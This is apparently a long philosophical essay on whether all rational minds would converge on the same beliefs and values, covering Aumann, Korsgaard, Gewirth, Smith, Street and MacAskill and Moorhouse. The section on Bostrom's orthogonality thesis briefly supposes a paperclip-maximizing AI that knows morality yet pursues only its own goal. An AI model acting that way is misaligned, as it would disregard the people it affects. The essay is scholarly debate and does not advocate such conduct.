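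The economist John Harsanyi had argued that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If so, rational people share a prior. Aumann admitted that the theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree, but noted that they may suspect each other of bias. Either way, the theorem can't show that an arbitrary mind would come to agree with us, because it assumes a shared prior. An ordinary mind and an anti-inductive one could know everything about each other's probabilities and still disagree.

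### Whether some priors are better

A defender of rational convergence can reply that the deviant minds have bad priors. One old standard for good priors is the principle of indifference, under which we treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the principle gives different results depending on how we divide up the possibilities. Treating every *proportion* of red balls as equally likely gives Laplace's rule, whereas treating every *sequence* of colours as equally likely keeps the probability of red at 1/2, even after a hundred red balls in a row.

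Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle only at the most basic level of explanation. The proportion of red balls in the urn explains the sequence we draw, so his proposal seems to favour Laplace's rule. But it would persuade a deviant mind only if that mind agreed that explanation matters in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers have largely given up looking for an argument, independent of experience, that picks out the right prior.

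Others favour priors that give more probability to simpler hypotheses. Every consistent mind must share a weak version of this preference. There are infinitely many hypotheses, but only finitely many that we can state in a given number of symbols, and the probabilities of rival hypotheses can't add up to more than one. So every mind's probabilities must eventually shrink as hypotheses get longer. Even a mind that preferred complexity would have to accept this argument, but it restricts priors very little, because the shrinking can begin with hypotheses too long for anyone to write down.

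A much stronger version is the "universal distribution", which gives some probability to every rule a computer could follow, and more to rules with shorter programs. A commenter on *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out that it dominates every computable rule for assigning probabilities, meaning it never rules out anything such a rule allows. Someone who starts from it can learn almost any pattern.

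The anti-inductive mind does not share this openness. Its rule is easy to compute, so the Blackwell and Dubins theorem implies that this mind is certain the universal reasoner's forecasts will come to match its own. If 80% of the draws continue to be red, the universal reasoner will learn to expect that, while the anti-inductive mind will keep expecting the universal reasoner to change its forecasts.

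Read the Sequences argues that natural selection would quickly have eliminated brains with anti-inductive priors. That is a good explanation of why we don't meet such creatures, and it gives us some reason to trust our own brains. But an anti-inductive mind could accept the whole history and conclude that, because so many minds like it have died out, it is more likely to survive. Yudkowsky doesn't expect to persuade such a mind, since his aim is to get as close to the truth as possible, not to win over every listener.

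These replies give *us* good reasons to prefer our priors. Apart from the weak point about long hypotheses, they don't give the deviant mind a reason it would accept. A defender of rational convergence can still call that mind irrational, but subjective Bayesians, who require only that a prior be consistent, would disagree.

### Data about value

People who disagree about an empirical question are usually uncertain enough for data to settle it. Two doctors with different expectations about a drug can run a trial, and if the trial is large enough, their priors will hardly matter.

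The urn has no obvious counterpart in ethics. Suppose one person thinks that only pleasure is good in itself, and another thinks that knowledge is too. Both may expect exactly the same observations about how people live and what they feel. Each observation is then equally probable on either view, so it leaves each person's odds between the two views unchanged, and no amount of such data will remove the influence of their priors.

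Two people who disagree about what is good might treat moral intuitions as further data. Most people feel, for instance, that a life of pleasant illusions would lack something important. If one of the two values only pleasure, that person can agree that people feel this and attribute it to evolution or upbringing. They then agree on the observation but disagree about whether it is evidence of what is good.

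Scientists also argue about what their data are. Brössel and Eder, in *Disagreement*, describe pathologists who examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Their value judgements led them to disagree about which borderline samples were cancerous, so they could also disagree about whether a given dose causes cancer. But they could look for evidence that doesn't depend on those samples, such as whether the exposed rats die sooner. Philosophers dispute whether ethics has any comparable test. Many Kantians hold that anyone who acts at all is already committed to morality, and that ethics therefore doesn't need such a test.

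## Kantian arguments that every agent is committed to morality

Immanuel Kant held that moral laws bind every rational being, human or not. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he says that if the command not to lie is a genuine moral law, any other rational beings that exist have to obey it as much as we do. He thought that anyone who believes in morality at all must admit that its law holds for all rational creatures "with absolute necessity".

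Kant points out that experience of human beings is only evidence of what holds under human conditions, so it can't establish a law for every rational being. Such a law has to follow from the idea of a rational will.

In *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, Beyleveld divides Kant's argument into two stages. First, each person necessarily regards their own existence as an end in itself, meaning something that matters in its own right and not only as a means. Second, every other rational being regards its own existence in the same way and on the same grounds, so each of us must treat them all as ends too.

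Modern constitutivists develop this idea by comparing acting with playing a game. They argue that just as someone who keeps ignoring the rules of chess isn't playing chess, someone who ignored certain norms altogether wouldn't be acting at all. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that this strategy has to establish both that the norms of rationality and morality follow from what agency is and that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional.

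If the strategy succeeds, moral arguments can start from premises that nobody could reject while continuing to act, so no agent could avoid their conclusions by rejecting a premise.

### From needing reasons to valuing humanity

In her 1992 lectures, *The Sources of Normativity*, Christine Korsgaard starts from how people make decisions. Unlike a thirsty dog, which simply goes to the water, a thirsty person can notice the thirst and ask whether it is a good reason to drink, since the water may be dirty or someone else may need it more. Once the person has asked, the desire no longer settles the matter, and they need a reason before they can go ahead.

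Korsgaard thinks that reasons come from principles. Reflective agents can always ask whether to accept a principle, so nobody can simply impose one on them. They therefore have to act on laws they give themselves. Korsgaard identifies this requirement with Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that we should act only on a principle we could will to be a law.

Unlike Kant, she denies that this requirement is already morality. Someone's law might be to act on whatever they want at the moment, or to serve their own interests over a whole life. The moral law requires us to act only on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together, and nothing so far has ruled out the other laws.

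People choose among these laws according to what Korsgaard calls their practical identity, a description under which they value themselves and find their lives worth living. Someone may value themselves as a friend, a parent or a member of a religion. These identities bring obligations. A psychiatrist doesn't reveal patients' secrets, for example, and people refuse to do some things because they "couldn't live with" themselves afterwards. But people have different identities, so at this stage of the argument they have different obligations. An egoist, who identifies as the steward of their own interests, may have no moral ones.

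Korsgaard then asks why it matters whether anyone lives up to their identity. Suppose you keep a promise because you are a loyal friend. You might have had other friends, or preferred solitude, but you needed some practical identity. Without one, nothing would have counted as a reason, and you couldn't have acted. You need an identity because you are human, which here means a reflective animal that needs reasons to act. Korsgaard concludes that your humanity is the source of all your reasons, so you must value it if you are to value anything.

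Korsgaard extends this argument beyond our species. She expects alien scientists to share our most general ethical concepts, such as "good" and "right", because they must have asked what they ought to believe and decided that the question was worth pursuing. She allows that their ideas of what is good or right might differ from ours.

One difficulty for Korsgaard's argument is that the source of a value need not be valuable itself. Thirst makes water valuable to a thirsty person, who would gladly be rid of the thirst. Korsgaard could reply that thirst matters only because the thirsty person does. That seems right, and someone who believed that nothing about them mattered would struggle to find a reason to drink. But a person could find a reason by valuing only themselves, or their children, without valuing a capacity they share with every stranger.

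*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) reads Korsgaard as saying that we all value the identity of a potential citizen in a "kingdom of ends", Kant's imagined community of all rational beings. Anyone who valued themselves in that way would already be close to morality, but an egoist will ask why they must do so.

### Whether reasons can be private

Korsgaard admits that even if everyone must value their own humanity, consistency doesn't force anyone to value other people's. It requires me to grant that your humanity gives you reasons, as mine does me, but we can agree about this and remain permanently at odds. Korsgaard uses "egoist" for anyone who thinks of reasons as private property. Such a person may care about others, but needs some special reason, such as friendship or a contract, to take their reasons into account.

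Her answer draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there can't be a private language. In his example, someone gives the name "S" to a sensation that nobody else could ever identify, and says "S" whenever it seems to come back. Whatever seems right to this person is right, so they can never use the word wrongly, and a word that nobody can misuse has no meaning.

Korsgaard argues that reasons also require the possibility of going wrong. There must be someone who lays down a law and someone who might break it. Within one person, the thinking self lays down the law and the acting self might break it. She holds that one person can bind another in the same way, so reasons are public from the start.

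She supports this with everyday examples. If you call someone's name, they find it hard to walk on without at least offering an excuse. When a student asks for a meeting and the teacher is about to go home, the two find a time together, rather than each consulting private reasons and announcing the results until they happen to match.

Korsgaard's main example is a stranger who is tormenting you. You ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The stranger realizes that they would resent it and would think their tormentor had an obligation to stop, simply because they are someone. You are someone too, so the stranger is obliged to stop. Korsgaard says this argument could fail only if the stranger heard your words as mere noise.

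The comparison with language doesn't establish this much. As Korsgaard herself says, Wittgenstein's argument allows people to have a personal language as long as somebody else could learn it. By the same reasoning, people can have personal reasons as long as others could understand those reasons. Chess players, for example, understand each other's reasons, but if White sees why Black wants to move a bishop, that gives White a reason to block the move.

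An interrogator who listens to a prisoner's pleas to learn what hurts most also hears more than noise. And the stranger could answer your question that they would hate such treatment and fight back, but wouldn't think their attacker had any obligation to stop. Few people could say this sincerely, which helps explain why the question often works. But then it works because humans tend to resent mistreatment, and Kant wanted a law that didn't depend on human nature.

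Beyleveld thinks Korsgaard didn't need the argument about language. In his view, it explains only why I must recognize you as an agent if you behave like one. If Korsgaard had already shown that I have a claim on you simply because I am an agent, it would follow by logic alone that you have the same claim on me. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove that agents must make such a claim.

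### Gewirth's proof

Gewirth published his proof in *Reason and Morality* (1978). A later version, *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, addresses the reader directly and starts from actions as ordinary as getting orange juice from the fridge. The steps below are adapted from Pomona College's *Gewirth's Argument* (2019), a handout for an ethics course:

1. I do something for a purpose.
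2. My purpose is good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve this or any other purpose, so they are necessary goods.
4. I must therefore have them.
5. Everyone else ought at least to leave my freedom and well-being alone.
6. So I have rights to freedom and well-being.
7. I have these rights because I am an agent with purposes.
8. So all agents with purposes have these rights.
9. I ought to respect the rights of the people my actions affect, as well as my own.

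"Good" in step 2 means only that the purpose is worth pursuing by the agent's own standards, so a burglar's purpose counts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* explains freedom as control over one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice, and well-being as whatever agents generally need for success, from life and health to education and income. Mountaineers and tomato growers both need freedom and well-being, though they need different equipment.

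Each step describes what an agent must think from its own point of view. Gewirth therefore claims to prove only that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, which is weaker than proving that they have them. But the weaker conclusion is the one that matters for whether an argument can compel assent.

Some critics object to the early steps because people seem to do some things without seeing any good in them, such as smashing their own crockery in a rage. Fix (2026) offers a constitutivist reading of the idea that we act for the sake of some good in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*. This reading allows for the supposed counterexamples and explains why they seem odd. Gewirth can probably accept such cases anyway, because an agent with even one purpose it considers worthwhile has a reason to value whatever that purpose requires.

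Donald Regan objects that an agent need not value nearly as broad a freedom as Gewirth supposes. Someone whose only project is copying a manuscript has little need for freedom to travel. Gewirth wants the broad freedom so that all agents will claim the same goods. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) defends him by arguing that prudent agents must identify with the role of an agent in general, whatever their purposes. This is sensible advice for humans, whose purposes change in ways they can't foresee, but the paperclip maximizer would be harder to persuade because its only purpose never changes.

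### From a need to a right

Step 5 is the first of the two most disputed moves. Gewirth argues for it by contradiction. Suppose I deny that other people ought not to interfere with my freedom and well-being. Then they may interfere, so it is permissible for me to be without freedom and well-being. But I have already accepted that I *must* have them. To avoid the contradiction, I have to accept step 5.

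The philosopher Martin Golding objected that an amoralist could refuse to talk about rights at all. Amoralists who decline to say that others ought to leave them alone aren't thereby saying that others may attack them. A hiker who meets a bear doesn't think the bear has a duty to let them pass, but doesn't give it permission to attack either. The hiker just needs to get away, and an amoralist could think of other people the same way.

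Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, replies that even an amoralist needs the word "ought". If something threatens my life and I can escape only by running, I must think that I ought to run. Gewirth infers that I ought to be free to run, and so that other people ought not to stop me. He calls the resulting rights "prudential" because they rest only on my own interests. He also argues that people can claim rights without an existing agreement, since slaves have claimed rights against masters with whom they had none.

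The amoralist can hardly deny the first "ought", but can deny that it places any demand on others. If two shipwrecked sailors are swimming towards a plank that can support only one of them, each can think "I ought to grab it" without thinking that the other ought to hold back. Each may also consider the other's efforts reasonable.

Bernard Williams made a similar objection to an argument he modelled on Gewirth's. Beyleveld agrees that Williams refuted that argument, but denies that it was Gewirth's. His own reconstruction, which Gewirth endorsed, relies on the principle that if I need something to achieve a goal, I ought either to get it or to give up the goal. If I need a boat to go fishing, I can decide not to fish. But I can't stop needing freedom and well-being by changing my goals, because I need them for any goal. So I ought to defend them whatever my goals are.

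Beyleveld then introduces a second agent, Brenda, and argues that I can't defend my freedom and well-being if she prevents me from having them, so I must hold that she ought not to interfere with them against my will. The conclusion about what I ought to do is plausible, but the sailors' case still counts against the one about Brenda, because the argument derives what she ought to do from what *I* need.

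### From my right to everyone's

The other disputed step is from my rights to everyone's. Gewirth supports it with a second indirect proof. If I say that I have rights only because I am an American, I must admit that I would have none if I were not. But the earlier steps are supposed to show that every agent must claim these rights, whatever its nationality. So being an agent must be enough to give me rights, and it must be enough for everyone else too.

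Whether this works depends on what I accepted at step 5. Let O(*y*, *x*) mean that *y* ought to respect and protect *x*'s freedom. Two different claims lead to different results:

| What I accept because I am an agent | What I must then accept about all agents |
|---|---|
| O(me, me): I ought to protect my own freedom | ∀*x* O(*x*, *x*): each agent ought to protect its own freedom |
| ∀*y* O(*y*, me): everyone ought to respect my freedom | ∀*x* ∀*y* O(*y*, *x*): everyone ought to respect everyone's freedom |

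An amoralist can accept the first row and still treat other people badly, because only the second row leads to morality. The step from me to everyone is legitimate in both rows, so the second row's conclusion follows if I must claim that everyone ought to respect my freedom. The dispute is therefore still about step 5.

Gewirth could secure step 5 by giving "ought" a purely prudential meaning. "Others ought not to interfere with me" would then mean that my purposes require them not to interfere, which every agent has to accept. But the general version would mean only that *your* purposes require *me* not to interfere with you, and I can admit that while interfering. Alternatively, "ought" could mean that other people have a reason to hold back. The general version would then give me a reason to hold back too, but an amoralist wouldn't accept step 5. The proof needs one meaning that is weak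 enough for step 5 and strong enough for step 8, and it is hard to see what that could be.

### Declining to be an agent

*Agency, Shmagency*, a 2006 paper by David Enoch, raises an objection that applies even if one of these derivations works. The rules of chess bind me only if I have a reason to play, and the rules can't supply that reason. Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whatever aim constitutivists consider essential to agency. In Korsgaard's theory that aim is to constitute oneself, roughly by making oneself a unified person through one's choices. When told that it isn't an agent without this aim, the shmagent replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent."

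Ferrero answers that agency differs from a game such as chess because we exercise it whether we are playing chess, giving it up, or wondering whether to play. We also exercise it when we ask whether there is any reason to be an agent, because weighing reasons for action is what agents do. Even someone who takes a sleeping pill to stop being an agent for a few hours makes that choice as an agent.

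Ferrero concludes that a shmagent that argues with us is already an agent. A shmagent that is truly indifferent to reasons isn't raising an objection, even if it happens to make the right sounds. He compares it to a parrot taught to recite Enoch's speech.

Enoch anticipated part of this reply and suggested that someone might take part in agency only half-heartedly, "under protest". Ferrero responds with the case of a person forced at gunpoint to go through the motions of chess. This person is only pretending to play, but nobody can intentionally pretend to be an agent without being one, because pretending is itself something that agents do.

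Ferrero's reply succeeds if agency means only the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them. Korsgaard also holds that agents aim to constitute themselves, and a being could presumably weigh reasons and argue with us without that aim. Ferrero accepts that such a being would threaten Korsgaard's theory but not constitutivism in general. He also leaves open whether anyone can derive particular norms from agency.

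Nobody who argues can deny having the general ability to act on reasons, but that ability doesn't obviously include any concern for other people's freedom. If Kantians define agency richly enough to yield morality, they can no longer assume that everyone who argues is an agent in that sense.

Another worry is that people can be stuck in an activity without having any reason to do it well. A prisoner can't leave the prison, but this doesn't give its rules any authority. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* answers that agency could give agents reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent. This is right as a general point, since someone may have had no reason to become a parent and still have excellent reasons to feed their child. But those reasons come from the child's needs, which matter anyway, and constitutivists still have to explain how the nature of agency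 could produce reasons by itself.

Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, accepts that an agent who tries to become a shmagent defeats itself, but argues that this overlooks beings that are already shmagents and are considering whether to become agents. Ferrero would say that anything able to consider the question is an agent, so the two disagree about how much a mind needs in order to deliberate. A claim about every possible mind must address Leffler's case, because possible minds include minds that never had the richer kind of agency.

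Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, argues that philosophers have misunderstood constitutivism, and that a hallmark of constitutive norms is a kind of *escapability*. The rules of chess, for example, don't apply to someone playing draughts. If all constitutive norms are limited in this way, they seem a poor model for Kant's moral law, which is meant to apply to every rational being. They might be a better model for norms of belief, since it is a mistake to believe that it is raining when the sky is clear, but not to merely imagine it.

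### What a successful proof would achieve

Suppose someone repaired these arguments and proved that rejecting morality contradicts something every agent must accept. The proof would be rationally compelling for any agent who understood it, because agents would rely on its premises whenever they acted.

The proof might still fail to produce assent. People often hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, and an agent that noticed the contradiction might decide to keep both beliefs. A mind like the one in Yudkowsky's gray man example could follow every step and still not believe the conclusion.

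A Kantian proof would also apply only to agents. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", beings that observe the weather and care about it but can't do anything. Such a being is still a possible mind. It could follow the proof and agree that agents are committed to morality without being committed itself, much as someone who never plays chess can agree about how the knight moves.

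Showing that agents can't avoid a belief also doesn't show that the belief is true. Ferrero discusses Barry Stroud, who made this point about similar arguments against scepticism. If the unavoidable belief were false, all agents would still assent to it. But a reflective agent might realize that it would hold the belief whether or not it was true, and so trust the belief less.

Agents who accepted a Kantian argument might still not act on it. Korsgaard grants that reflection "does not have irresistible power over us" and says that we punish ourselves with guilt and regret when we ignore it. Agents with different emotions might find it easier to ignore. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing what we ought to do, as a matter of fact, doesn't settle what to do. He is criticizing realists, who think that moral truths are independent of our minds.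 Constitutivists seem better placed, because they start from the agent's own decisions. But someone who has proved that they ought to spare a rival still has to decide whether to do it, and they may care more about winning than about avoiding a contradiction among their commitments.

Agents who accepted the proof and acted on it would still have plenty to disagree about. Korsgaard says little about which obligations we have, and she allows that moral obligations may conflict with other obligations and not always override them. Gewirth's more definite principle requires agents not to interfere with one another's freedom and well-being, and to help those who can't secure these goods themselves when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves. But two societies could accept that principle and still disagree about what makes a life worth living, or what to do with the resources of other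 star systems. Whether they would eventually agree depends on what else they value and how reflection would change those values.

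## Convergence of values under ideal reflection

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would all want the same things, whatever they wanted to begin with. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, picks out two claims in the book. Smith says that people have reasons for action only if the desires of fully rational creatures would converge (p. 173), and that we can have some confidence that they would (p. 187).

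Smith wanted to explain how morality could be objective without adding anything mysterious to the natural world. He proposed that something is desirable if we would want it once our beliefs and desires were beyond criticism. If everyone's desires converged under those conditions, morality would not be relative to each person. Otherwise, something could be desirable for you and not for me.

Derek Parfit made a similar prediction about beliefs in *On What Matters* (2011). He hoped that people would have similar normative beliefs (beliefs about what anyone ought to do or want) under ideal conditions, in which they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, shared the same normative concepts, thought carefully about the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. He thought that if we had strong reasons to expect deep disagreement even then, it would be hard to keep believing that we can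 recognize normative truths.

Parfit could be right even if Smith is wrong, because people might agree about what is good and still want different things. Parfit's prediction would be trivially true if we assumed that everyone who disagreed was under a distorting influence.

### Reasoning from the motives we have

Bernard Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. Someone who wants a gin and tonic but mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, because they would not want to if they knew what it was. In Smith's summary of this view, a fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes using imagination, for example to work out what would make an evening entertaining.

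Williams applied this to a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. We can call him cruel and wish he were different, but in Williams's view he has no reason to treat her better if no sound deliberation would lead him there from his present motives. People who start with different motives can therefore deliberate perfectly and end up wanting different things.

Smith accepted most of this account but added that a fully rational person isn't depressed or apathetic and tries to make their desires fit together into a justified whole. He expected this last requirement to make people's desires converge. As argument changes what people believe is desirable, their desires change to match, and he thought better arguments would lead everyone to the same beliefs.

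Smith argued that differences of taste, which look like a counterexample to convergence, are differences in people's circumstances. He preferred beer to wine, and no argument seems likely to change that. But beer drinkers and wine drinkers can all agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar.

Sobel thinks this may work for tastes but not for what Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is happy to eat it in any situation where he likes it. But he wants not to be cruel even in situations where he would want to be cruel. Some people hold personal ideals, such as always dressing fashionably, in the same way, without thinking everyone must share them. Smith's full convergence would require rational people to agree on which preferences are mere tastes and to share all their ideals, which is much more than agreeing about morality.

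Smith's claim on page 173 also implies that if rational people's desires didn't converge, nobody would have any reason to choose an ice cream they like over one they find disgusting, or even to avoid pain. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and Smith has since stopped applying the claim to reasons outside morality.

Smith's historical evidence for convergence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped end disputes that once looked hopeless. Sobel replies that many of the successful arguments contained factual or logical errors. Others worked because the audience was in no position to object, or because both sides had the same moral education. Smith gave no cases in which good reasoning led very different cultures to agree, which is the evidence he needed. Even those cases would involve only humans, while his claim covers every possible agent.

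### Smith's second attempt

Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) called his original defence of convergence a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and arrives at a coherent set of beliefs and desires, but only Shinger ends up a utilitarian.

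When people reason from different premises to different conclusions, at most one of them can be an ideal reasoner if ideal reasoners agree. To say which, we would need to know whose premises deserve belief. Michael Smith couldn't identify the right premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he had defined the desirable as whatever ideal reasoners would want. In 1994 he blamed such disagreements on groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what counts as either without assuming which conclusions were right.

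Smith's new argument starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, feeds successfully off its host. Smith holds that the best agents reliably do what they have reason to do, and would still do it if circumstances were somewhat different. But other agents can get in the way, and so can an agent's own later self, if it wants different things. Smith concludes that every ideal agent wants all agents to have the abilities they need to pursue their goals, and wants not to interfere with them. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) bases two moral principles on this approach.

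This convergence would be much more limited, since ideal agents could differ about everything else. Smith grants that the argument leaves the content and weight of the two desires very vague, and suggests that societies may have to agree on rules to settle the details.

Smith's argument has the same weakness as the Kantian ones. My success is more secure if you don't want to interfere with me, but my not wanting to interfere with you does little to protect it. Smith can reply that the standard for an ideal agent must be the same for everyone. But a powerful agent might agree that it falls short of this standard and not care, since falling short of a standard doesn't by itself give it a reason to improve.

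### The ideally coherent Caligula

Sharon Street, a constructivist, accepts that ideal reasoners could want terrible things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that any normative truths there are depend on what rational agents would agree to under certain conditions. In Street's version, facts about a person's reasons follow from that person's own value judgements, together with the non-normative facts.

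On this view, people can still be wrong about their reasons. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* adapts Street's example of someone who judges that they must get to Rome immediately. If flying is the only way to get there in time, they have a reason to fly, whether or not they realize it. Someone with a nut allergy who wants a bowl of chilli that contains nuts usually has a stronger reason to refuse it, because their desire for a long life is connected to so much else they value.

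The ideally coherent Caligula, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor who values torturing people for fun, makes none of these mistakes. He knows all the non-normative facts, makes no errors of logic, and has no other values that count against torture. Street concludes that this Caligula has reason to torture people. Gibbard had used such a character in 1999 to criticize Korsgaard.

According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), Street distinguishes moral reasons from reasons overall to make her view of Caligula easier to accept. We can then call his torture immoral while granting that he has, overall, no reason to stop. But this also means that Caligula could agree with our condemnation and carry on.

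Caligula is a simpler case than some of Street's other eccentrics. One of them, taken from Parfit, is a man who cares about his pleasures and pains like anyone else, except those that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. As *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains, one version of this man comes to care about the agony as soon as Tuesday arrives, so his earlier and later selves have conflicting preferences. That objection doesn't apply to Caligula, who wants the same thing every day.

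Moral realists answer that Caligula has a reason he cannot see. His victims' agony counts against torturing them whatever he values, much as a fossil is evidence about the past even if it doesn't persuade a creationist. Parfit similarly held that we all have reasons to avoid future agony, whatever we value. On this view, Caligula knows every non-normative fact but fails to know a normative one.

If being "fully informed" includes knowing the moral truths, Caligula isn't fully informed, and fully informed people trivially agree about morality. If it doesn't include them, he is fully informed and disagrees with us. Realists can choose either definition, but neither gives them an argument that would change his mind.

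Street also asks why realists think they are the ones who see the truth, when countless other coherent sets of values are possible and people who held them would be just as confident. In a passage that *moral lottery* (2011) quotes, she compares realists to someone who insists, without independent evidence, that they have won the New York Lottery. The post replies that the main problem with this analogy is the odds it assigns. Every lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but someone who knows what agony is like needn't think that "agony is bad" and "agony is wonderful" are equally likely to be true.

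Similarly, the possibility of anti-inductive minds doesn't make us give up our own expectations about urns. The reply shows that realists can reasonably keep their confidence, but it doesn't give them a neutral test, since they can't determine by observation whether they or Caligula has the right values.

Even if Caligula came to believe the moral truth, he might not act on it. Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that realism about value follows from his general views about facts and knowledge with little further argument. Clarke-Doane largely agrees, but doesn't think that facts about value settle what to do. On his view, Caligula could learn that torture is wrong, just as he might learn that it is expensive, without settling whether to torture.

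### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. By "intelligence", he roughly means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, such as a mind too simple to represent a complicated goal.

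According to the thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee a motive to act on moral knowledge. This is compatible with there being moral truths and with intelligent minds discovering them. The paperclip maximizer could know the correct moral theory in full and use it to predict what philosophers will say. The thesis also leaves open how common such minds are and which ones anybody will build.

Moral realists who are internalists, meaning they think moral beliefs motivate by themselves, can object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the moral truth and therefore care about it. Bostrom anticipated this objection and replied that a mind might be excellent at planning yet lack another faculty it needs to fully grasp moral facts. If so, his orthogonality thesis still holds, but such a mind would lack some moral knowledge as well as the motive to act morally. An internalist therefore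 can't accept the example of a paperclip maximizer that knows the moral truth and is completely indifferent to it.

Smith offers a more recent realist objection. If every possible ideal agent wants to help others and not interfere with them, a mind that wants only paperclips isn't an ideal agent. That would refute a version of the thesis that concerned perfectly rational agents, but Bostrom's version concerns skill at getting what one wants. Smith counts magpies and great white sharks as agents, though they can't think about reasons, so he must allow that an agent can have this skill without being ideal.

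### Drifting apart

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in Forethought's 2025 essay on convergence, consider whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", or WAM-convergence. The relevant motive is to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor only because they care about the poor lacks this motive, because they wouldn't change course if they learned that something else was better.

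People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think this agreement may not last. Health is useful on almost any theory of a good life. Once everyone is healthy and technology can produce very specific kinds of life, the theories will recommend different ones. Someone who values only pleasure might aim for an unchanging state of bliss. Someone who thinks a good life means satisfying one's preferences might reject this, because a person in that state would have hardly any preferences left.

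In one analogy, moral reflection is like walking. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, whatever directions they take. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree today mainly because they have reflected so little.

The essay also describes reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction. Two such walkers who start together will typically be about 140 steps apart after 10,000 steps. But if good arguments also pull both of them towards the same point, closing 1% of the remaining distance at each step, they will typically stay only about ten steps apart, however long they walk. The random walk alone therefore shows what happens if nothing pulls people together, and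 defenders of convergence believe that something does.

Advanced AI might draw people's values together by correcting their mistakes. Bostrom once compared our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all, and better thinkers might settle questions that we have failed to answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI will probably reason about ethics better than any human. But people may ask their AI advisers to work within a religion or ideology they already hold, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. They may also ignore the advice. For example, someone who suspects that endless reflection would leave them unable to justify favouring their partner over strangers would probably still favour their partner.

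In the essay's main argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider moral realism and antirealism separately. If realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but the moral truth may be far from what they currently want. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this truth to strike most people as weird or even alien, so many who learned it wouldn't be motivated by it, and others would avoid learning it.

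This expectation is reasonable but not certain. Realists who treat our firmest intuitions as evidence will expect the truth to agree with many of them. They have less evidence about new kinds of digital minds or how many people there should be. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a near-best future depends on getting such questions right.

If antirealism is true, there is no independent moral truth for people's values to converge on. On the simplest form of subjectivism, one outcome is better than another if you prefer it. People have different preferences, partly because each cares especially about their own survival. More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what an idealized version of you would prefer. But if there were one objectively correct way to idealize a person, subjectivists would have to accept the kind of objective standard they set out to avoid. If people instead choose how to idealize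 themselves, their idealized preferences may differ.

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the choices that remain open "free parameters". Two people who both become classical utilitarians, wanting as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible, would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which of the vast range of possible experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. People who also value things besides pleasure must decide how to trade them off, and exactly how fast the value of each falls as there is more of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there are so many possible answers that shared human preferences could not lead two people to the same ones.

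The strength of this argument depends on how independent people's choices are. If two people answer ten open questions at random, each with three plausible answers, they have about one chance in 59,000 of agreeing on all ten. If something they share gives them a 90% chance of agreeing on each question, the chance rises to about 35%. Humans have much in common, so they may agree much more often than random choosers would. But the real questions have far more than three possible answers, and MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that even a small disagreement could make each side lose most of what it values.

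### Choosing how to idealize

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that something is valuable for you because an idealized version of you would value it, focusing on the idealizing process itself. Idealizing seems simple for a machine with its goal written in one place, since we could give it more knowledge, leave the goal alone, and see what it does. But humans have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, and idealizing a person means deciding what to do with them.

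One of Carlsmith's characters, Giovanni, believes three things that can't all be true:

- It is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is fine to buy a suit rather than donate the money to save a distant child.
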